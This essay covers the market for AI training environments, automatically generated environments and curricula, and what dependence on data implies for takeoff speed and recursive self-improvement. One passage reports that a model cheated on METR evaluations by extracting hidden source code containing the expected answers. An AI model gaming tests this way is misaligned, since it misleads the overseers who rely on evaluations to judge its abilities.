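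Other researchers think laboratories buy so many environments because models learn poorly from each one. In interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025, Andrej Karpathy pointed out that agents can't keep learning on the job as a new employee would, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that models generalize much worse than people. Sutskever compared a model to a student who excels at programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career.

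If a new training method let a model learn as much from one task as it now learns from ten, developers could get the same results from $1 billion of tasks as they now get from $10 billion. Learning on the job could save even more, because customers' ordinary work would replace some of the purpose-built tasks. But no one knows how much research it would take to find such methods, so we can't compare the return on a dollar spent on that research with the return on a dollar spent on tasks.

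The evidence on how well today's models generalize is mixed, and much of it comes from people who sell environments. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalization occurs but has "fundamental limitations". Foody says that Mercor's 1,800 tasks also improved GLM 4.7's results on GDPval, a test based on professional work in 44 occupations. Both claims are good for sales, since customers need environments for every kind of work if generalization is limited, but get more from each purchase if it helps with several kinds.

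### Observations that would separate the candidates

A laboratory could compare tasks, checking and computing by repeating Mercor's training run with an extra $500,000 for one of the three, in a separate run for each. The money would buy 250 more tasks at $2,000 each (an increase of 14%), pay for almost two hours of expert checking on each of the existing 1,800 tasks, or double the computing. Testing the resulting models on new tasks would show which purchase helped most. At $2,000 per task, environments are the bottleneck only if 14% more tasks help more than either the extra checking or twice the computing. At $200 per task, the same money would buy 2,500 more tasks, an increase of 139%, and environments would be much more likely to be the bottleneck.

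Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they can watch the market for training tasks. If good tasks are scarce, the price of well-checked ones should rise while the number sold grows slowly. Laboratories might also reuse old tasks more often or leave chips idle because they have nothing useful to train on. If prices fell as volumes grew, supply would be keeping up with demand.

If models improved as fast at work for which laboratories had bought few environments as at work for which they had bought thousands, that would be evidence of generalization, and environments would matter less than their sellers claim. Rane says, without giving measurements, that models from different companies are becoming less alike as some laboratories focus on coding and others on business customers. This suggests that a laboratory's choice of training tasks still strongly affects what its models do well.

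### Coding, office work and science

Coding tasks are easier to produce than most because programmers have already written so many problems, solutions and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated system that turned 21,336 of about 450,000 pull requests (under 5%) into tasks without anyone writing them by hand. Even so, Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their private code. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's tests even though some are better designed. Computing power is probably the tighter limit on progress in fixing bugs, but the grader may well be what most limits progress in designing software that other engineers can maintain.

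The case for an environment bottleneck is strongest in office work. Builders have to copy the applications, fill them with realistic messages and files, and write rubrics that fit many acceptable answers. Foody also says most people report that 60% or 70% of their work tasks involve dealing with others, and he guesses that only about 1% of tests measure this. In Mercor's training run, the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Such a large gain from a modest number of tasks suggests that the model had lacked practice more than basic ability, although some of the gain may come from learning the format of Mercor's own test.

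Some companies already have the software and usage data that others are trying to reproduce. Google, for example, owns widely used document and spreadsheet programs and can see how people work in them. Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to delay Google's use of this data for training more than technical problems will.

Science faces a different limit because some of its graders are physical experiments. A single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. If each experiment cost $500, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, compared with $480 for the computing in Mechanize's projection. Periodic Labs, which is building a laboratory for automated experiments, plans to test ideas in simulators first so that the model needs fewer physical trials. Medra plans to use hundreds of robots to produce biological data for other developers. Robots can run more experiments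 at once, but many biological experiments take days, and the model can't learn from one until it has finished.

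## Can models build their own environments and curricula?

Language models can already write simple training environments for a tiny fraction of what suppliers charge for hand-built ones. Small models trained in these environments have become better at using tools and solving puzzles. But most of the environments contain bugs, and the method works best where a program can check the result, which is also where people find environments easiest to build.

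### Agent World Model

Agent World Model is a pipeline that builds small business applications, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to make 1,000 environments, with GPT-5 doing the writing:

1. GPT-5 invents descriptions of applications, such as an online shop. A filter keeps those in which users create, change or delete records, and removes near-duplicates.
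2. For each application, GPT-5 writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
3. It designs a database and fills it with invented records. If a task is to cancel an order, the database has to contain that order.
4. It writes a Python program with tools that an agent can call, for example to look up a customer. The average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.
5. For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. A model acting as judge reads this comparison along with the record of the attempt and decides whether the task is complete.

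The pipeline runs the database and the program as soon as GPT-5 has written them. If something crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and the faulty code and writes a new version, up to five times. Most pieces worked on the first attempt. The whole process cost less than a dollar per environment, whereas a supplier charges about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website.

The repair loop catches only errors that stop the program. If the code for a shop doesn't reduce its stock after a sale, the program still runs and the loop misses the bug. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, found bugs in 74, and classified 14% of the tasks as impossible because of those bugs.

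Wang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on benchmarks they had not used to design the tasks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services.

| Model size | BFCLv3, before and after | τ²-bench, before and after | MCP-Universe, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
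| 4 billion | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| 8 billion | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

As a baseline, the team trained the same models on the same tasks but used GPT-5 to simulate the environment by generating the response to each tool call. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly less than with no training. A program with a database records that the agent has cancelled an order, but a model simulating the environment may later generate responses that treat the order as active.

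The gains on BFCLv3 are less impressive than they look. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 27 points on the simplest tasks but only 1 point on the hardest. The team had also adapted the benchmark so that models reached every tool through two general-purpose functions, and the training may have taught the models to use that interface. When a separate team tested the same trained model on a later version of the benchmark, it scored 40.0, compared with 40.4 for the original Qwen3.

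### EnvScaler and Agent-World

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) checks that each environment responds correctly as well as that its code runs. One agent sends the environment 100 requests, including invalid ones such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. Another agent reads the source code and judges whether the environment responded correctly. Environments that passed less than 85% of these checks were discarded, which left 191. *EnvScaler*'s graders inspect the final state and give partial credit, so an agent that meets three of four conditions scores 0.75.

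Two teams tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with EnvScaler and got opposite results on two versions of BFCL. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 17 points below the original Qwen3 model on BFCLv3, although it beat their own model on τ²-bench. Agent-World reports that it scored 7 points above the original on the later version. Differences this large between test set-ups make it hard to tell which pipeline makes better environments.

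In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University and ByteDance generated 1,978 environments. To make them more realistic, an agent searches the web for real data to fill their databases. After a round of training, the pipeline tests the model on new tasks, a diagnosing agent looks for patterns in the model's failures, and the generator writes more tasks of the kind the model failed.

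Two rounds of this raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 52.4 to 55.8 on the later version of BFCL, and from 29.5 to 38.1 on a set of database tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and some of the gain may reflect extra practice. The models had started by imitating 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model, so distillation accounts for part of their overall performance.

### SPADE: one model as designer and solver

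Agent World Model's generator doesn't change as the trained model improves. In *SPADE*, a single Qwen3 model both designs environments and solves them, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The designer receives a passage from a mathematics or science text, along with earlier environments that the solver found hard. It writes a new game as a Python program and adds a short hint.
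2. A program discards games that don't run.
3. The solver plays each game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
4. The solver trains on the games without hints for several rounds.
5. The designer receives its reward, and the scores from both roles update the same weights.

The designer's reward is

0.4 × gap + 0.6 × band.

The gap, SPADE's estimate of regret, is how much the solver gains from the hint. It is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with negative gaps counted as zero. The band term is highest when the solver wins 40% to 60% of its games without the hint, and it falls steadily outside that range.

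The designer does best with a game that the solver wins about half the time without the hint and nearly always with it. The band term alone wouldn't be enough, because a game decided by a coin toss also has a 50% win rate. No honest hint helps with a coin toss, so such a game has no gap between the win rates with and without the hint.

The researchers compared SPADE with two fixed collections of environments. The same Qwen3 model wrote one in advance, and people had built the other, the 400 environments of RLVE. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles:

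| Model size | Untrained | Fixed, model-written | Fixed, human-built | SPADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

About four fifths of the largest model's gain came from four sets of puzzles, the benchmarks most like the games it trained on. Its scores in competition mathematics rose by only about a point. The two smaller models did better in competition mathematics after training on the human-built environments than after SPADE.

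A fixed collection of games from GPT-5.5, a stronger designer, brought the largest model to only 53.0. But GPT-5.5 also had no record of earlier games and couldn't adjust to the solver, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. Even with designer training, only about a third of the games late in the run were at a useful level, meaning that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time.

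Developers can also adapt task difficulty without training the generator that writes the tasks. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's pass rate on 100 starting tasks. A generator then wrote a harder, easier or merely different version of each, with a target pass rate of 50%. Training on the new tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 40.0% to 49.2% on a benchmark of command-line work. The best method that did not use the pass rate reached 46.8%, so most of the gain came from having suitable new tasks rather than from adjusting their difficulty to the model.

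### Experience and human choices

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives a general reason to expect automatically built environments to outperform hand-built ones. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods based on search and learning overtook those programs as computing power grew. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, extend the argument to human-written data. They argue that models that imitate people will run short of good examples, so agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

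By this reasoning, hand-built environments are only a temporary aid, because models can write more environments as computing power grows. SPADE offers some support, since its lead over the human-built collection was 1.6 points with the smallest model and 5.3 with the largest. However, three model sizes from one experiment aren't enough to establish a trend.

The usual reply is that people still choose what models learn and what counts as success. AlphaZero needed no human games, but people had decided what it means to win at chess. In SPADE, people chose six kinds of skill for the games to practice, such as spatial reasoning and optimization. When the researchers allowed only two, the largest model's average score fell from 58.3 to 53.7, losing more than half of the gain.

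Experience replaced hand-written tasks in this experiment, but SPADE still relied on human knowledge as a source of variety. Without passages from the mathematics and science texts, the average fell to 53.5, and the designer at one point produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results or a resting heart rate, and they suggest that users could guide which measurements count. People would then have much less to specify, but someone would still have to decide how much lost sleep a better exam result is worth.

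### When checking is easier than solving

A model can start from an answer and build a problem that it couldn't otherwise solve. For example, it's easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product. Similarly, a model can break a working program and ask another model to repair it. The first model doesn't need to be good at finding bugs, because it inserted this one itself.

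A measurable outcome can have the same effect. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 write machine-learning research tasks, each with a baseline program to improve and a script to score the result. Of 914 candidate tasks, 555 passed an automatic check. GPT-5 failed to beat the baseline on 195 of these in up to 256 attempts at each. The scripts could still detect a better solution than any GPT-5 found, because they only have to measure performance.

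Some of those 195 tasks may be impossible, though. The automatic check required a task to run and produce a score, but not to have room for improvement. Agent World Model has the same problem. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed the same 69% of its longest tasks, and we can't tell how many of those were broken rather than hard.

Requiring a solution removes impossible tasks, but it can also remove the most valuable tasks. Agent-World keeps a task only if an agent reaches a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts, so it discards tasks far beyond that agent. Wu and colleagues require a reference solution to pass the generated tests. This shows that the tests accept one answer, but not that they reject wrong ones. A model that misinterprets its own task may make the same mistake in both the solution and the tests.

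Grading with both code and a model helps. Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 on BFCLv3 when only code graded its attempts, 55.5 when only a model did, and 65.9 with both. The code supplied evidence about the database, and the model judge could allow for faults in the environment. When GPT-5.1 judged the same attempts five times, its verdict flipped in about 9% of cases, which is fairly consistent, though a judge can repeat the same mistake each time.

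Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the checker has to confirm that something is absent. To confirm that a legal memo hasn't overlooked an important case, a reviewer may have to repeat the whole search. Confirming that a program has no security holes is often harder than writing the program. A model that can't do such tasks well probably can't write reliable graders for them.

Tests by METR support this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports on work that includes designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluation has much the same parts as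 a training environment, with tasks, tools and a grader. But METR's researchers may have judged the designs by a higher standard than training requires, since a model can learn from many environments that no expert would find interesting.

Generated environments are also hard to make realistic, because a generator can reproduce the complications of real data only if it has information about them. Agent World Model's databases contain 129 records on average, all invented, while a real company may have millions, with duplicates and fields that employees use in unofficial ways. Agent-World uses web data, which helps with public facts but doesn't cover the private habits of an office.

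### Greenblatt's threshold

In a September 2025 footnote to the Redwood Research post on environments, Ryan Greenblatt estimated when models would be able to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He guessed that engineers take a few days to create a new kind of environment, so models would need at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He thought this might be three years away.

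We can compare this guess with METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a person would need. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's result for GPT-5, which came out the month before Greenblatt wrote. At 80% reliability, GPT-5 could handle 25-minute tasks. Reaching 24 hours takes a 58-fold increase, or 5.8 doublings.

Reaching the threshold in three years would require a doubling about every six months. Newsroom America describes METR's original trend as a doubling every four months. At that rate, models would reach the threshold about 23 months after GPT-5, in July 2027.

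Measurements from 2026 don't clearly show which pace is right. METR (2026) found that the result of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Models may also improve more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend in METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from the chart had predicted. If building environments is more like this work than like METR's tests, July 2027 is too early.

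But Greenblatt has underestimated AI progress before. Zvi notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but it is a reason to take dates before 2028 seriously.

The 80% requirement may also be the wrong test. If an automatic check can reliably pick out good environments, a model that builds one only one time in five would need five attempts on average, and even at $100 each these would cost far less than a hand-built website. Without such a check, a model that succeeds 80% of the time would still produce one faulty environment in five, and training would reward whatever the faulty graders accept. The threshold is probably too strict for software tasks with good tests and too lenient for work that needs expert judgement.

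Some laboratories already use environments that models helped to build. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek used an automatic pipeline to create thousands of them for its V3.2 model, and Alibaba's Tongyi team used a similar method to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. Neither company has released its pipeline or its environments, so outsiders can't check their quality.

Labs also still buy tasks from human experts, paying about $2,000 each for legal tasks, which suggests that they can't generate equally good ones for a few cents. Greenblatt expected models to help people substantially in building environments well before they could build good ones alone, and the market in 2026 looks much like that. Models can write the applications and fill the databases, but experts still write and check many of the graders.

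## What does dependence on data and environments imply for takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasts range from weeks to decades, partly because people disagree about how much a machine needs before it can think well. If every field needs its own texts, tasks and graders, AI can advance only as fast as someone produces them. But one good idea might be enough for a fast takeoff if it led to a compact program that could learn any field for itself.

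### Content and architecture

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate about takeoff speed on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would start improving itself and leave everything else far behind within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". He thought intelligence was mostly architecture, meaning a few deep insights into how to learn. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning a large store of facts, routines and strategies. In a passage collected in Issawiki's *Architecture*, he compares minds to cities, which improve gradually because nobody knows enough to redesign so many interdependent parts at once. On this view, many companies would build up content and trade it, and no single project would get far ahead of the others.

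Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had to show both that minds need content and that there was no master trick for learning or producing it. Pretraining looks a lot like such a trick, since a short program absorbs much of what people have written on nearly every subject.

It is unclear whether material learned this way counts as "content". Issawiki raises this question about larger and better datasets and doesn't find an answer in the debate. Some of Hanson's remarks suggest that he meant knowledge people enter by hand. He admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense facts for computers, and thought such coding had to continue until systems knew enough to learn by reading. Language models learned to read without such coding, so if that is what he meant, he was wrong. But he also defined content as the small, modular features of a system. Training data fit this definition well, because a laboratory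 can add a set of legal tasks without changing anything else.

Who has to produce the content matters more for takeoff. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, has argued that the amount of information in a trained network's weights is irrelevant, because training fills them in automatically. He would instead count the hours programmers spend on each domain. By that measure, web text took AI companies very little work, since other people had already written it. A legal task with a rubric, however, can cost $2,000. Pretraining therefore supports Yudkowsky's view, while the market for environments looks more like what Hanson described, with suppliers selling the same products to competing laboratories.

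The two men also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, which learned Go in 2017 without human games. Yudkowsky saw it as a simple design that did not need centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson compared it to linear regression and sorting algorithms, which are simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. A few such tools had not produced anything close to general intelligence, and he doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson said that a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform would push them towards Yudkowsky's view, as would long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

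By 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had gone further against Hanson than he himself had predicted. He was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems". The short training code supports him, but data and environments have grown enormously, and AI systems have become much more complex if we count them. Yudkowsky also admitted that the surprise counted against part of his own theory, because if scaling alone could produce human-level systems, the world might spend some time with them before any foom began.

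Later readers of the debate have criticized both men. One who checked their predictions put Hanson slightly ahead, largely because Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power. Others replied that Hanson's emphasis on hand-built knowledge left little room for deep learning to work at all. Readers also pointed out that developers mostly retrain models without reusing parts of old ones, as Yudkowsky would have guessed. But they noted that the most useful models depend heavily on imitating human experts, which fits Hanson's view.

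The debate leaves three possibilities for takeoff. People may have to keep supplying the specification field by field, models may learn to supply it themselves, or someone may invent a learner that needs far less of it.

### If people have to supply it

Takeoff would probably be gradual if practice in one field transferred poorly to others and models couldn't write reliable graders for work that is hard to check. AI would then improve one occupation at a time, as experts wrote tasks for each. Automating AI research wouldn't remove this limit, because the automated researchers would themselves lack the expert judgement they were trying to teach the models.

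Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress was data progress moved him slightly towards longer timelines. He compared the industry's spending on expert examples and environments to the era of expert systems. He reasoned that if models need so much help, they still lack the core ability to learn that a real general intelligence must have. Covering all human knowledge by hand would be extremely expensive and slow, and it seemed to him unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

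The cost might be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each needs 20,000 tasks, about eleven times as many as Mercor used in its training run. At $2,000 each, the tasks would cost $40 billion, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. If each task took ten hours, 100,000 experts could write them all in a year. The real totals could be much higher, since tasks go out of date and longer ones take more work, but even field-by-field progress could take years rather than decades.

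AI progress could also speed up without any automation of research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an economic loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more data and computing to improve the models further. They expect such loops to work more slowly than those inside a laboratory.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

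Some people argued that laboratories had been training on poor environments, so progress would jump once good ones arrived. In the September 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt replied that better environments were already part of the trend, and he thought they had driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. Steady progress is the sum of many hard-won advances and would slow if they stopped.

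Greenblatt also argued that a laboratory that moves more effort into environments has to take it from other work that is probably almost as useful, so the net gain is smaller than the gain from the environments alone. He counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that had massively broken the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly generative pretraining. That suggests roughly a one in ten chance of another each year, and there is no particular reason to expect it to involve environments.

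The argument is a good reason not to treat every new technique as a turning point. It is weaker if the process that produces the advances changes, because a trend based on people building environments doesn't include the effect of models taking over most of that work. Greenblatt accepted that this could make progress faster than exponential, but he expected the effect to build gradually.

### If models supply it themselves

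Automatic pipelines can already produce simple environments. If they could produce good ones in every field, better models would build better environments, which would train still better models. This would be one route to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without matching growth in hardware.

Forecasters often summarize the strength of such a loop with a number r, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

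In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software efficiency also doubles the rate of research. If S is cumulative research effort, then

dS/dt = k · S^r,

where k is a constant. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 times as long |
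| 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 20 months. A shortage of chips or some other limit would stop them before then, but the change could still be very large.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In its 2026 review, Epoch AI points out that they assume software becomes three times as efficient each year, whereas its own best guess is ten times. It says that correcting this should raise the estimates several-fold. The correction looks closer to a doubling. When growth is steady,

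r = log(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / log(yearly growth factor of research effort),

and replacing 3 with 10 in the numerator multiplies r by 2.1.

One reason to lower the estimates is that some of the measured efficiency came from designs that save more computation in larger training runs, so it depended on the runs getting larger. Suppose the measured r is 1.2, but half of the efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger runs. With a fixed amount of training computation, r would be only 0.6, and each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last. Epoch AI knows of no model that explicitly accounts for this.

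Better data may partly avoid the limit. A review by Epoch AI suggests that better reinforcement-learning environments alone might drive a software intelligence explosion, since they could make a model more capable without a larger training run. The review doesn't estimate how far this could go, and it notes that gains from data may also depend on scale. It concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author thought before writing it, but still possible.

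Even free environments would need computing power, because a model has to practise in them. In Mechanize's 2025 estimate, a task uses $480 of computing over five training runs. If the task costs $2,000 to buy, making it free would let a laboratory train on about five times as many tasks for the same money. If the computing instead costs $2,400, as Mechanize projected for longer rollouts, the laboratory could train on only 1.8 times as many. Further progress would then have to come from cheaper computing or from models learning more from each task.

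Research on data may be unusually easy to automate. In a data ablation, researchers remove one source from the training mix, train a model on the rest and see which abilities get worse. An AI system could plan hundreds of such comparisons and interpret the results, and many need only small models. However, results from small models may not hold for larger ones, as Mohri and colleagues found with their filters, so some experiments have to be large and expensive.

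### The part that doesn't speed up

Suppose 90% of the work of building environments becomes 100 times faster, while the other 10%, perhaps the experts' final checks, doesn't change. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 0.9 hours for the automated part and 10 hours for the rest, which is 92% of the new total. The job is about nine times faster, and even if the automated part took no time, it could never become more than ten times faster.

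The effect on AI research as a whole would be smaller. If building environments makes up a third of the work and nothing else changes, making that third nine times faster makes the work as a whole only about 1.4 times faster.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain what they call growth spurts. They imagine two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is fast at first, then stalls as the unimproved process accounts for nearly all the compute. A spurt can also end because a process has a natural ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

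A laboratory can avoid slow expert checks by building more environments that don't need them, such as those for coding and mathematics. Models' progress might then accelerate in these subjects but not in legal work or management. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which help to improve AI software, and broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones, because only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically while people still have to supply the specification for much other work.

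Time lags matter as well. In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the strength of the feedback is

R = χ · a / σ,

where a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity and χ is the share of that benefit that survives review, testing and deployment. The denominator σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. But the next generation has to exist first. With R = 1.5 and six months between generations, an initial gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year, however fast the research itself goes.

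Burtsev also shows that laboratories can reach this point together when none could alone. Suppose that each of two laboratories turns a gain into a further gain 0.7 times as large through its own work, and also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither would accelerate in isolation, but together they have an R of 1.1. Hanson expected shared content to spread progress across many companies. In this model, sharing does that and can also make the whole industry accelerate.

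### If a new kind of learner needs far less

Byrnes expects a much more sudden takeoff because he thinks someone will discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, even with more environments, and his argument for a sudden takeoff has little to do with automated research.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at two bits each), much of it unrelated to the brain. He once guessed, with very low confidence, that the innate wiring and settings of the neocortex might take only a few kilobytes to describe. Humans with this same brain design went on to invent farming, science and spacecraft, though no engineer had prepared a training environment for any of them.

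He illustrates the difference with a restaurant. To teach a language model to run one, developers might collect emails and files from many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A person who opens a restaurant learns on the job instead. If an AI could learn like that, most of the purpose-built specification would be unnecessary.

Byrnes guesses that a system of this kind could train from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. Once an early version did anything impressive that language models couldn't, he thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to turn it into a superintelligence. The corresponding figure in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, is millions of person-years. Byrnes estimates that the change would take zero to two years, even if AI did none of the research.

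Greenblatt doubts the transition would be so sudden. Developers would have a weaker version of the new algorithm first and could combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. The algorithm might begin a thousand times less efficient than the brain and be useful only on a very large cluster. Closing that gap would take three years if efficiency rose tenfold each year, and more than six if it rose threefold. Greenblatt also estimates that AlphaGo Zero's method needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one.

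Byrnes replies that weak versions of the new learner would attract little attention, because language models would still do everything better. He also thinks that adding imitation of human text would hinder the learner. He argues that a smooth takeoff requires something to hold progress back after the system becomes impressive but before it becomes superintelligent, and he can't see what that would be. Greenblatt answers that the low efficiency of the early versions would hold it back.

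Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether it matters how an AI learns. Greenblatt thinks an AI that builds its own restaurant simulator would be about as good as one that learns on the job, provided it could do so quickly and cheaply. People also prepare for hard tasks by going to school. Byrnes answers that collecting training material is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the material doesn't exist.

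The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but it is little help in predicting when anyone will find one. Nor does it show that such a learner could manage without content. People thousands of years ago had much the same brains as we do but did not build spacecraft. Issawiki lists this as a point in favour of content, because the change since then was in culture. A new learner could read what that culture has written, so it might need a great deal of content but very few purpose-built tasks. Someone would still have to decide what to reward, and Byrnes expects this to take a lot of work if the system is to be safe.

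### The acceleration of 2026

The best evidence so far on whether models are speeding up their own development is METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better versions of itself.) CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

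This counts somewhat against the idea that human work on data sets a firm speed limit. 80,000 Hours explains that hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. That reasoning is more convincing against a single large batch of data as the cause than against a laboratory buying more and better environments every month. Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence, so outsiders can't tell how well the study distinguished between these two possibilities.

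Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the twofold figure understates how much AI speeds up research work. Computing power, data and research work all contribute to progress, but AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. If research work produced half of the progress before, its contribution would have to triple for total progress to double. The argument assumes that AI doesn't produce data, which is only partly true now that models write training text and environments. To the extent that they do, research work may have sped up less than Linch infers.

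Greenblatt wrote in September 2025 that he expected steady progress, and METR dates the start of the acceleration to the following month. But he had argued only that better environments wouldn't push progress above the trend, and he had allowed that AI-driven research might. METR's explanation is consistent with that. He was less accurate in expecting the effect to arrive slowly.

The acceleration doesn't yet show that the process feeds on itself. If the pace of progress doubles and then stays constant, progress got a single boost. A self-reinforcing loop would increase the pace again with later generations. The speed of progress alone can't settle the question, because more staff or more chips can also produce rapid progress, and in Burtsev's model a self-reinforcing loop can be too weak to notice at first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates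 to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly two months before METR published its study. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, computing or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when

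r · x · 6.5 > 1.

Here x is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when training computation, or software efficiency, grows by a factor of about 2.7. Assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year gives an r of 1, so an extra point has to add at least 15% to research effort.

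To estimate the actual figure, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The team thinks the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the loop seems too weak to sustain itself. It also expects the figure to be rising, because recent model improvements have helped researchers more than earlier ones did.

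This result reverses if software efficiency grows tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, because r is then 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But if engineers were twice as productive rather than four times, the estimate would be 4.4%, below both thresholds. The calculation is useful as a list of what laboratories would need to measure, but its inputs are too uncertain to determine whether they are above or below the threshold. It also isn't independent of METR, where Cunningham works.

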